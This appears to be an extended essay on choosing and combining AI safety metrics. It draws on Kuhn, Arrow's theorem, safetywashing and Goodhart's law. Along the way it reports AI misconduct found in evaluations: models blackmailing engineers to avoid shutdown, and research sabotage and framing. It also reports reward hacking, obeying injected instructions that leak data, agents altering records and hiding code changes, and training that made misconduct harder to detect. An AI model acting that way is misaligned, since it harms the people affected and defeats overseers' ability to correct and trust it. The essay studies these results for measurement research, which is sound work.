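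The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) measures a much broader construct. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades nine companies, not individual systems, on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators range from benchmark results to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give letter grades in the domains they know, weighting the indicators as they see fit. The institute converts the letters into numbers (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C, 0 for an F), averages the experts' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33, an F.

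The last step gives every domain a sixth of the total, however many indicators it contains. Existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, has four indicators. Information sharing has ten, one of which is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. If an expert weighted the indicators within each domain evenly, each one on existential safety would count for 1/24 of the overall score and each one on information sharing for 1/60. Weighting the domains equally is a reasonable default, but it is still a decision about what matters. Anthropic's C+ combines a B+ for information sharing with a D+ for existential safety, so the overall grade would mislead a reader who cares mainly about existential safety.

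Converting scores into letter grades hides some differences and exaggerates others. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic scored 2.67 and OpenAI scored 2.31, but both got a C+ despite the gap of 0.36. In the next edition, OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03, to 2.28, and its grade dropped to a C. The lower score may not reflect any change at OpenAI, since the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators between the editions.

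The average also conceals disagreement, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Two Bs and two Fs average 1.5, as do two C−s and two D+s, and a reader would probably want to know which grades were given.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduces a narrower composite index in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right response depends more on judgment or context. The score averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on refusals. The index includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise rank first.

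Whether a mean prevents this depends on the kind of mean, which few readers of a leaderboard would think to ask about. Suppose an ordinary average gave the refusal rate on harmful requests twice the weight of the answer rate on harmless ones. A model that refused everything would score 0.67, while one that refused 60% of harmful requests and answered 75% of harmless ones would score 0.65. A harmonic mean, which F1 uses, would give the first model zero.

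A profile keeps the scores separate. The safety company Gray Swan publishes one, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best model at resisting instructions hidden in the material it read, following them 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a 62.8% rate of reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task. A single grade for Google would have obscured both results.

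Profiles are harder to read than a single number, but they allow some comparisons without any weights. Wang and colleagues reported separate scores for 18 models on R-Judge specificity, resistance to hidden instructions and avoidance of harmful tasks. One model can be ranked above another if it does at least as well on all three and better on at least one. By this rule, o3-mini ranks above nine of the other 17 models, and 11 of the 18 rank below at least one other model. Allowing for errors in the scores, a developer could set aside those 11 before deciding how much each kind of safety matters. Choosing among the remaining seven requires that decision. More benchmarks make the choice harder because the rule eliminates fewer models, and few models will beat another on all 17 of Gray Swan's.

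### Whether simplicity is a sign of truth

In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, Norton argues that simplicity is not in itself a sign of truth. He says that when simplicity has guided scientists well, that was because it stood in for background facts about their subject. If he is right, simplicity alone is no reason to trust a single number more than a profile.

Norton's example is again Copernicus. Seen from the earth, the planets appear to wobble in a coordinated way. Ptolemy's followers had to treat the coordination as a coincidence, whereas Copernicus traced it to a single cause, the earth's own motion. On Norton's account, the simpler system deserved more belief because of facts like this one, and astronomers could not have relied on simplicity without them.

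By this argument, anyone who publishes a single safety score must show that the failures it covers have something in common. Sometimes there is evidence for this. Models ranked similarly across AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, so a single AgentDojo score probably loses little. But we have no good reason yet to think that a single score for agent safety in general would measure one thing. In the data from Wang and colleagues, the median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22, and a standard statistical check found no shared factor behind them, although 18 models are too few to rule one out.

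Simplicity also has a more modest use that involves no claim to truth. In his preface to Copernicus's book, Osiander wrote that astronomical hypotheses need only give the right calculations. When two constructions predicted the same motions, he wrote, an astronomer would choose the one that was easier to grasp. A regulator could use the same argument to choose the simpler of two metrics, but only if they always lead to the same decision.

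The philosopher Helen Longino is more suspicious of simplicity. In the 1990s she proposed alternatives to Kuhn's list, including heterogeneity and complexity. Heterogeneity favours theories that treat differences between individuals as real, not as departures from a standard type. Complexity favours theories in which several factors influence one another over those with one controlling cause. She did not claim that these always lead to the truth either, and thought the right criteria depend on the subject and the aims of the research.

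Her preference for heterogeneity would count against averages that cover very different users. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers 1% of the time to most users, but 20% of the time to the one user in twenty who writes in a minority language. Its overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.95%, which is slightly better than the rate of a chatbot that gives harmful answers 2% of the time to every user.

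Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, bring similar ideas to machine learning from feminist epistemology, which studies how people's social position affects what they know and notice. They examine methods that give each input to a model a number for its influence on the output. Many of these methods require the numbers to add up to the total effect. This makes explanations tidy, but inputs often interact, so it may not be possible to divide the effect among them. Hancox-Li and Kumar accept that the requirement can suit some purposes, but they object to designers calling it desirable without saying for whom. They also cite research in which data scientists trusted charts they could not explain.

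Composite safety scores often add up their parts. Suppose an attacker can steal data only if an agent obeys an instruction hidden in an email and also gets past a check on outgoing messages. Agent A always obeys but never gets past the check. Agent B obeys half the time and, independently, gets past the check half the time. Both have an average weakness of 0.5, so averaging gives them the same score, even though agent A never leaks anything and agent B leaks data in a quarter of attacks.

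Hancox-Li and Kumar also recommend avoiding universal benchmarks, or using them with extreme caution, and testing methods on people with real problems to solve. That would be expensive for a regulator with dozens of models to assess, and they concede that tests without context make comparison easier. Norton's argument also applies to complexity, which is no more a sign of truth than simplicity is. If one fault lowered all 17 scores in a profile, a single problem would look like 17. But Hancox-Li and Kumar are right to ask whom a simplification serves. A hospital and a games company have different reasons to worry about a chatbot. Each can work out its own ranking if the publisher releases the separate scores and the weights along with the overall grade, but not from the grade alone.

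## Fruitfulness: whether a metric leads to new findings and safer systems

Kuhn considered fruitfulness a less standard criterion than the other four, but especially important to scientists' actual choices. A safety metric, like a theory, can be fruitful in his sense by revealing something nobody had noticed. In 2025 Anthropic published tests that placed AI agents in fictional ethical dilemmas, and models from across the industry sometimes did things like blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the company's follow-up work in *Teaching Claude Why*. They found that in one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They also attributed the misbehavior to a gap in their safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, with hardly any examples of an AI using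 tools.

A metric should also be fruitful in a second sense: people who work to improve the score should end up with safer systems. A metric can have either kind of fruitfulness without the other. A test might reveal a failure that nobody knows how to fix, while a count of leaked passwords might guide useful repairs for years without teaching anyone anything new.

Both kinds of fruitfulness are hard to judge in advance. A British Society for the Philosophy of Science review of a book by the philosopher Chris Haufe describes the "puzzle of promise", which is how scientists can justify adopting a new approach for its future results when only the old approach has produced any. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn could answer only by appealing to faith. Someone choosing a safety metric has a little more to go on, because existing models already provide evidence about what raises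 the score.

### Comparing safety scores with general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed the best-known test of this kind. It checks whether scores on a safety benchmark rise because of work on safety in particular, or rise anyway as models become more capable. If they rise anyway, a developer can present a gain in general capability as a gain in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. This can happen even when the developer does not intend to mislead anyone and the reported score is correct.

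They began by giving each model a single capability score. They ran 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled the results so that every benchmark had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If *z* is a model's rescaled result on a benchmark and *w* is the weight of that benchmark, then

capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

The weights spread the models' scores as widely as possible, subject to the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Statisticians call this weighted sum the first principal component. It captured 70.8% of the variation in the results, so one number summarises these models' capabilities fairly well. The scores ran from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

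Ren and colleagues then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, after reversing any scores where higher meant less safe. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the 12 capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
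| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as awarding a scholarship | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists them | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the answer the user favours | −0.67 |
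| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −0.88 |

Researchers had used MT-Bench to measure alignment with human preferences, but Ren and colleagues found that its correlation with capability was 0.787, higher than the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability, and a benchmark's name was a poor guide to whether it was one of them. BBQ, the bias benchmark described earlier, has ambiguous questions, which the passage does not settle, and a control set, in which the passage gives the answer. The correlation with capability was −0.37 for the ambiguous questions and 0.77 for the control set. Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind has nevertheless reported results on the control set as a safety metric.

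### Two ways to score calibration

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. For a model that states the same confidence *c* every time and is right a fraction *a* of the time, the score splits into two parts:

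Brier score = (*a* − *c*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

Only the first part measures calibration. The second depends on accuracy alone, and shrinks as a model gets more answers right (provided it is right more than half the time). Suppose model A always claims to be 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Model B always claims to be certain and is right 90% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which is much better than A's even though B is overconfident.

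The alternative, root mean square calibration error, keeps only the first part and takes its square root, giving 0 for A and 0.10 for B. Across chat models answering the same general-knowledge questions, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.955 with the Brier score and 0.201 with calibration error. Image classifiers showed the same contrast. The Brier score misleads when people use it to compare different models, but it still works for comparing two methods of calibrating one model, because the accuracy then hardly changes.

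Ren and colleagues would rather build a control for general capability into the metric, as calibration error does, than ask researchers to compare only models of equal capability. They doubt that such norms last. Early research on how well image models handle blurred or noisy pictures controlled for general capability, but later work gradually returned to measures that did not.

### What later work confirmed and changed

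Later evidence supports the single capability score. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation in a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026. On a larger and newer set of models, Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to one another, though the privacy and unsafe behaviour benchmarks were negatively related to capability.

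The individual correlations are less stable. With 26 models, an unrelated benchmark would show a correlation beyond ±0.40 by chance about one time in twenty, and the real uncertainty is greater because eight of the models came from one family, Qwen 1.5. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between general knowledge and specificity on R-Judge with their first nine models, but it fell to 0.16 when they added more models.

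A correlation can also depend on how testers ask the questions. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists an early finding that the largest models without chat training were the least truthful, and another that larger models did better on TruthfulQA when a prompt encouraged them to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 on TruthfulQA even for models without chat training, but they first showed each model some ordinary questions and answers, which may explain part of the difference.

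Researchers also have to choose how to measure capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) used ratings from LMArena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, as a measure of general capability, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between those ratings and models' safety. Ren and colleagues had tested an earlier version of the same ratings as a measure of *alignment*, and found a correlation of 0.62 with capability. Anyone who reports a "capability correlation" therefore needs to say what they counted as capability and which models they included.

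### What a correlation with capability can show

When a safety metric correlates strongly with capability, its score may rise without any work aimed at safety, but the rise can still be a real gain in safety. If a chatbot gives fewer wrong answers about drug doses because it knows more medicine, its users are safer, whatever the developer intended. Ren and colleagues accept that a real safety property that correlates strongly with capability will probably improve as models grow, and they conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that will not go away by themselves. That seems right for someone deciding which research to fund, but a hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know how often it is wrong and has little reason to care why its error rate fell.

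The same growth in capability can make a model more dangerous in other ways, as the WMDP result suggests. A developer who reports only the benchmarks on which scores improve with capability would therefore misrepresent the overall risk, even if every reported gain was real.

The correlation also doesn't show what causes higher scores. Companies that can afford the largest models may also spend the most on safety training, and either model size or safety training could raise the score. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, better general knowledge went with fewer successful attacks, at a correlation of −0.47. After the researchers removed each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03, so a model with unusually good knowledge in one language was not unusually hard to attack in that language. This adjustment removes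 overall differences between models, so it cannot show whether more capable models are safer in general. But it does show that a sizeable raw correlation need not mean that knowledge itself protects a model.

A low correlation with capability is even weaker evidence that a metric is good, as Ren and colleagues say. A coin toss would have a correlation near zero, and the "hibiscus" rule presumably would too. A strongly negative correlation is harder to interpret. WMDP's biology questions rank models in almost exactly the reverse order of a capability test, so the ranking gives a buyer little new information. The benchmark can still be fruitful, because a researcher who tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model can use it to check whether the method worked.

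A score that predicts something its designers did not build into the test would be better evidence of fruitfulness. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) tested seven existing safety benchmarks for this. The researchers trained models further, rewarding exploitable behaviour, and compared the harmful conduct that emerged with the models' earlier scores. Most of the benchmarks failed to predict it. The sycophancy benchmark did best, but only where the exploit depended on working out what the user wanted to hear, a failure much like the one it already measured.

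### How a fruitful metric wears out

A metric that passes all these tests may still stop being useful. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later restated this in its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this to AI benchmarks. A score is informative only while it correlates with the property it is meant to measure, and working to raise the score weakens that correlation.

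This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model and releases one with the best safety score. Half the versions have a true safety of 86 out of 100 and half have 78, and the test scores each version four points too high or too low with equal probability.

| True safety | Error | Score | Number of versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | +4 | 90 | 25 |
| 86 | −4 | 82 | 25 |
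| 78 | +4 | 82 | 25 |
| 78 | −4 | 74 | 25 |

The average version has a score of 82 and a true safety of 82. The developer releases a version that scored 90 but has a true safety of 86. Choosing by score therefore improved safety by four points, half the apparent gain of eight. The score overstates the gain because the top versions rank highly partly through errors that happened to raise their scores.

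When true safety and the errors both follow bell curves, the general rule is

expected real gain = apparent gain × *V*(true) / (*V*(true) + *V*(error))

where *V* is the variance, a measure of spread. In the example both variances are 16, so half the apparent gain is real. If the errors were spread three times as widely as the true values, only a tenth of it would be. This also suggests why a popular metric deteriorates. Once developers have fixed most of the failures that it detects, their systems differ less in true safety, and error makes up more of any lead.

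In this example, choosing the best score never does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises mathematical results on when it can. The result depends largely on whether extreme errors in the score are more common than extreme values of the true goal. If they are rarer, selecting harder on the score keeps helping. As they become more common, a very high score is more likely to come from a very large error, so further selection stops helping and sometimes makes the true outcome worse. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues that showed this pattern. Optimising a stand-in measure more strongly first improved performance by the better standard, then reduced it.

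Deliberate gaming is different because the developer knows that the score is misleading, as when they train a model on the test questions or run ten tests and publish only the best result. Adaptive overfitting, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it, falls between the two problems. Developers never see the questions but adjust their models after each result, so information about the test gradually leaks into their decisions. Training can also exploit a flaw that no person intended to use. If a judge model gives higher scores to long answers and the developer trains on its verdicts, the new model may learn to write longer answers instead of better ones. Rules against cheating could deter deliberate gaming, but they wouldn't address an honest developer's choice of the luckiest of 100 versions.

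### The blackmail test after training

In a recent case from safety training, Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious fix for the blackmail problem they had found. They used Claude to write tens of thousands of scenarios structured like the tests, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI behaved well.

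Training lowered the average rate of misconduct from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Adding careful ethical reasoning to the training responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1% on these tests. But this kind of training did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits of other situations. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer overall.

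Next they tried training data that looked quite different from the test. In these conversations, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This data improved scores on the original tests by the same amount with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on the broader audit. Similar scores on the original tests could therefore reflect a narrow fix or a more general one, and only the audit distinguished them.

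The released models fit this account. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models also differ in other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are stronger evidence. All of this evidence comes from one company's own models and audits. Kutasov and colleagues still think it is sensible to train on a test to fix a narrow fault, such as a particular jailbreak, where the test covers most of what needs fixing.

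### Measures kept out of training

The usual remedy for a worn-out benchmark is new or secret questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends keeping a private test set and refreshing benchmarks regularly. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) is a safety benchmark designed to be refreshed, and its modernised prompts proved harder on average, especially for models that were already more compliant with harmful requests. That doesn't show that the old prompts had worn out, since the new ones may be inherently harder. A tester could check by comparing models from before and after the old prompts became popular. If only the later models do much worse on the new prompts than on the old, they have probably adapted to the old ones.

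Keeping the test questions secret would not have been enough in Anthropic's case. The training scenarios were similar to the test but not identical, and more secret scenarios about blackmail would probably have produced the same reassuring result. The audits were informative because they covered other kinds of situations. A held-out measure therefore needs to cover different kinds of situations from the training data, and the developer has to avoid training on anything that closely resembles the measure.

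Even then, a good result on the held-out measure is only a partial check. Canale illustrates this with a toy model that compares the level of alignment measured by ordinary tests, the level measured by an audit, and the true level. Suppose a developer has corrected 15 failures, and two more exist that the ordinary tests never detect. Those tests would put alignment at 100%, because the developer has corrected every known failure. The true figure is 15 out of 17, or about 88%. An audit that finds each hidden failure with a probability of 80% would put it at about 90%. An audit that raises no false alarms can overstate alignment but never understate it.

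Held-out measures also become less reliable with use. If a developer audits 100 versions and releases the best, the audit score has the same upward error as in the earlier example. Developers can limit this problem by reserving at least one measure for the final version and using it rarely. But if they find a serious failure with that measure, they will want to fix it, and any training aimed at the failure makes the measure less independent next time.

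Developers therefore need a supply of new tests as well as protection for the old ones. After progress in reducing blackmail, researchers at Anthropic explored a broad range of simulated workplaces and found four new kinds of failure: agents altered records, hid a change to computer code, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf. The researchers hope others will measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. The original blackmail score was already near zero for some models, so it would have given nobody a reason to do this work.

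## When the criteria conflict: can a rule combine them?

Improving a safety metric on one of Kuhn's criteria often makes it worse on another. Checking responses against a list of stock refusal phrases is simple but makes crude mistakes. Weighting failure rates by prevalence and severity widens a metric's scope, but each weight is another estimate that may be wrong.

If one metric were best on all five criteria, people could weigh the criteria however they liked and still choose it. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* argues that scientists with different priorities can settle on one theory for this reason. For example, it ranks Newton's physics above the Cartesian physics of the time on every criterion. No current safety metric seems to be best on all five, so someone has to decide how much each criterion counts. Kuhn thought no shared algorithm could make that decision.

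### Four rules for three metrics

Suppose a team must choose its main measure of resistance to misuse from an automatic attack success rate, a harm estimate that weights each kind of failure by how often it would occur and how bad it would be, and an expert review of long red-team sessions. The team grades each metric on every criterion from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), and everyone accepts the following grades, which are invented for illustration.

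| Metric | Accuracy | Consistency | Scope | Simplicity | Fruitfulness | Sum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 17 | 4 |
| Harm estimate | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 3 |
| Expert review | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 16 | 3 |

If the grades are added up, the harm estimate ranks first. If the median is used, which is the middle grade when all five are in order, the attack success rate ranks first. If accuracy takes priority over the other criteria, expert review ranks first.

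The team could also compare the metrics in pairs and prefer the one that does better on most of the criteria. The attack success rate beats the harm estimate on consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness. The harm estimate beats expert review on consistency, scope and simplicity. But expert review beats the attack success rate on accuracy, scope and fruitfulness. The comparisons form a cycle, so whichever metric the team picks, another beats it on three of the five criteria.

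The team agrees on all 15 grades and disagrees only about the rule for combining them. It needs a reason for choosing one rule over another, and it should choose before it sees the grades, because afterwards anyone with a favourite metric could look for a rule that ranks it first.

The winner under the sum depends on how many points each grade is worth, even though the sum may seem the most neutral of the four rules. A 5 is better than a 4, but the grading doesn't specify by how much. If a 5 were worth ten points and the other grades stayed the same, expert review would win with 26 points, against 23 for the harm estimate and 22 for the attack success rate. If a 4 were worth six points and a 5 seven, the attack success rate would win with 23, against 22 for the harm estimate and 20 for expert review.

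### Arrow's theorem applied to criteria

Kuhn's difficulty was that scientists can combine the criteria in many acceptable ways and have no neutral reason to prefer one. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, raised the more worrying possibility that no acceptable way exists. He treats each criterion as a voter who ranks the rival theories, which makes choosing a theory formally the same as holding an election. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that no rule for combining voters' rankings of three or more options can meet four modest conditions. For safety metrics, the conditions would be:

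- The rule produces an overall ranking, whatever rankings the criteria supply (unrestricted domain).
- If one metric beats another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall (weak Pareto).
- No single criterion settles the overall order every time it favours one metric over another (non-dictatorship).
- The overall order of two metrics depends only on how each criterion orders those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

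The last condition is the least obvious. Suppose the team awards two points for first place on a criterion and one for second. All three metrics in the example then tie with five points each. If the team drops expert review and compares the other two metrics, the attack success rate beats the harm estimate on three of the five criteria, although neither metric has changed.

The other rules that use only rankings also fail. If accuracy comes first, the other criteria have no effect on the order of any two metrics that differ in accuracy, which violates Arrow's condition against dictatorship. Pairwise majority produces no ranking when the majorities form a cycle. Arrow's theorem shows that any other such rule would also break at least one condition.

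Okasha points out that it matters whether there are many acceptable rules, as Kuhn thought, or none, as Arrow's theorem would imply. If there are too many, people can look for extra conditions to narrow them down, or accept that reasonable scientists will use different ones, but neither response helps if no rule is acceptable.

### Replies to the theorem

Scientists do seem able to choose between theories rationally, so philosophers have looked for the condition that fails. The problem disappears when there are only two options, because majority voting then satisfies all four conditions. Kuhn's examples mostly involved two theories, but many scientific choices involve more. Climate researchers, for example, compare numerous models. A developer choosing a safety metric also has dozens of candidates.

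Another possibility is to accept accuracy as a dictator and use the other criteria only to break ties. Scientists disagree about whether accuracy should always come first. In the survey that Ward discusses, 50% of natural scientists agreed that a theory may conflict with some of the relevant data if it unifies phenomena that had seemed unrelated, and 35% disagreed. Okasha objects that someone would still have to decide which criterion breaks the first tie, and that real data contain errors, so the theory that fits them best may have fitted the errors too. A safety metric can overfit in the same way. If developers tune a judge model until it matches a few hundred human labels perfectly, it may have learned the labellers' mistakes, and a judge that matches the labels slightly less well could do better on new responses.

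Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, rejects the condition of unrestricted domain because a rule need not handle rankings that could never occur. New data can change which of two theories fits better, but not which is simpler. In his toy model of science, which has seven theories and two criteria, at most 511 of the more than two billion combinations of rankings in an unrestricted domain are possible. Metrics are similar, since no test result could make a long expert review simpler than an attack success rate.

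In his reply, *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015), Okasha accepted the criticism but did not think it removed the threat. Mathematicians have derived the same impossibility from weaker versions of the condition, so Morreau still had to show that some acceptable rule exists for the rankings that can occur. According to *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice*, Nguyen has since pointed out a proof of this.

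Morreau also found a related limit, which applies to neutral rules. A rule is neutral if it ranks any two pairs of options the same way whenever the criteria rank them the same way. When the options are varied enough, no neutral rule can satisfy both weak Pareto and non-dictatorship, even if each option's simplicity is fixed. This result seems more relevant than Arrow's to a standards body, which would want to publish one rule and apply it to many different sets of metrics. Morreau adds that science as a whole does not need neutrality, because accuracy and simplicity might reasonably differ in importance between ecology and physics.

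Okasha himself favoured giving the rule more information than rankings contain. The economist Amartya Sen had shown that a voting rule can escape Arrow's result if it uses the strength of people's preferences and can also compare them between people. Knowing the strengths without being able to compare them is generally not enough. Statisticians already make such comparisons between criteria when they choose among models of noisy data. The Akaike criterion, for example, gives each model

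score = log-likelihood − *k*

where the log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the data and *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. It sets an exchange rate between accuracy and simplicity, because an extra parameter is worth adding only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1.

Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that scientists can often do this. In the 1940s, biologists debated whether genes consisted of protein or DNA, and neither theory had any parameters to count. Some criteria, such as fruitfulness, may only ever rank theories. Okasha replied that he largely agreed and had claimed only that the method works in some cases. Safety metrics seem closer to Stegenga's examples. A benchmark's reliability and its judge's rate of agreement with human labels can both be precise figures, but nobody knows how much of one makes up for a loss in the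 other, and fruitfulness has no comparable figure.

### Majority judgment

Grades contain more information than rankings but require less than measurements do. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes that scientists grade every theory on every criterion using one set of words, such as Excellent, Good and Fair. (*Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* avoids Arrow's theorem in a similar way.) Infinitely many rules then satisfy a list of conditions much like Arrow's. Adding up points is one of them, but Boyer-Kassem objects that the points are arbitrary and that a single mistaken grade always affects the total.

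He recommends majority judgment, which Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed for ranking wines and political candidates. A theory's overall grade is its median grade. If two theories tie, the scientist compares the grades on either side of the median, and then those further out if necessary. The theory with the higher grades wins. If one theory has both the higher grade above the median and the lower grade below it, the theory whose grades are closer together wins.

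In the example, the attack success rate comes first with a median grade of 4. The harm estimate and expert review tie at 3. The grades on either side of the median are 4 and 3 for the harm estimate and 5 and 2 for expert review, so the harm estimate comes second.

The median is also fairly resistant to mistakes. If the harm estimate's 5 for scope should have been a 2, its sum would drop from 18 to 15, moving it from first place to last, but its median would still be 3. Boyer-Kassem wanted to go further and ensure that an exaggerated grade on a criterion that conflicts with the overall result could not change that result. No rule that meets his other conditions can do this for every pair of theories. Majority judgment is the only one that does it for polarised pairs, in which the higher one theory's grade is on a criterion, the lower the other's is.

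Kuhn's problem remains, because someone still has to choose the weights. Boyer-Kassem supposes that an astronomer around 1600 gave both Ptolemy and Copernicus a Good for accuracy. Ptolemy also got a Good for consistency and a Fair for simplicity, while Copernicus got a Bad for consistency and a Very Good for simplicity. Ptolemy wins the tie-break because his grades are closer together, but Copernicus wins if simplicity counts double.

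Majority judgment has two further problems as a rule for choosing safety metrics. It assumes that a 4 for simplicity represents the same level of merit as a 4 for accuracy, and someone who shares Stegenga's doubts about comparing criteria could reasonably doubt this too. It also ignores which criterion each grade is for, so a metric that barely tracks safety can make up for this by being simple and consistent, which it should not be able to do. Suppose a fourth metric gets a 1 for accuracy and a 4 for everything else. Its median is 4, and it beats the attack success rate on the tie-break, so it would come first overall. Even counting accuracy three times would leave its median at 4.

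### Minimum standards before any trade-off

One remedy is to set minimum standards first, as Douglas does for theories, and compare only the metrics that meet them. In the example, a minimum of 3 for both accuracy and consistency would exclude the attack success rate and expert review, leaving only the harm estimate. A minimum of 2 would exclude nothing, and a minimum of 4 would exclude all three. The choice of threshold can therefore decide the outcome as completely as the choice of combining rule, and it needs just as much justification.

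Judges' error rates can partly justify a minimum standard for accuracy. An imperfect judge may be good enough to compare two systems whose scores are far apart, but not two whose scores are close. The standard should therefore specify the differences in score that the metric has to detect.

A minimum standard can also be too strict for some uses. For example, the low consistency of expert review is a serious fault when the goal is to estimate how often a system fails, but it matters much less when the experts are only looking for failures to fix.

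### Weights fixed by the purpose

The weights can also depend on the purpose. Researchers looking for unknown failures need findings that are real and lead to further discoveries, so they might count accuracy and fruitfulness twice. A developer deciding whether to release a system needs a correct answer that covers the whole range of risks, which favours accuracy and scope. A regulator who routinely compares many companies needs results that outsiders can reproduce and understand, which favours consistency and simplicity. The table shows the sum for each metric, with the median in brackets.

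| Purpose | Counted twice | Attack success rate | Harm estimate | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Accuracy, fruitfulness | 23 (4) | 25 (3) | 26 (5) |
| Release decision | Accuracy, scope | 21 (2) | 27 (4) | 24 (3) |
| Regulation | Consistency, simplicity | 26 (4) | 24 (3) | 19 (2) |

Each purpose has a different winner, but the sum, the median and pairwise majority now agree on it, and pairwise majority no longer produces a cycle. Counting the chosen criteria three times instead of twice gives the same winners by sum and by median. Only the accuracy-first rule still picks expert review for every purpose.

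With other grades the rules might still conflict, so a clear purpose may not always settle the matter. But the example suggests that a team arguing about formulas should first check whether its members have the same purpose in mind. The purpose can also be hard to identify. A regulator deciding whether to ban one particular model, for example, is in much the same position as the developer and should probably use the developer's weights.

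### A practitioner's list

People who design safety evaluations have their own criteria. According to one practitioner, an evaluation should measure something researchers can study rigorously, be informative across a wide range of ability, concern clearly worrying capabilities, and motivate a useful response.

The first two overlap with Kuhn's criteria. Rigour includes accuracy and simplicity, though it includes simplicity for a reason Kuhn did not give. Each arbitrary choice in a test's design gives its designers another chance to get the result they wanted, so it is easier to convince onlookers that a simple test was not rigged. Providing information across a range of ability is a kind of scope. A pass-or-fail test such as the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a person in conversation that it is human, is useful only around the time systems begin to pass it.

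The last two criteria differ from Kuhn's. For Kuhn, a fruitful theory leads to discoveries, whereas an evaluation that meets the fourth criterion leads people to act. Whether an evaluation meets the third criterion depends on the audience. The practitioner prefers tests of hacking or deception, which many people worry about, to tests of whether AI can automate AI research. He thinks the latter alarm only people who already believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. One reader replied that many others would start to worry once such automation was under way.

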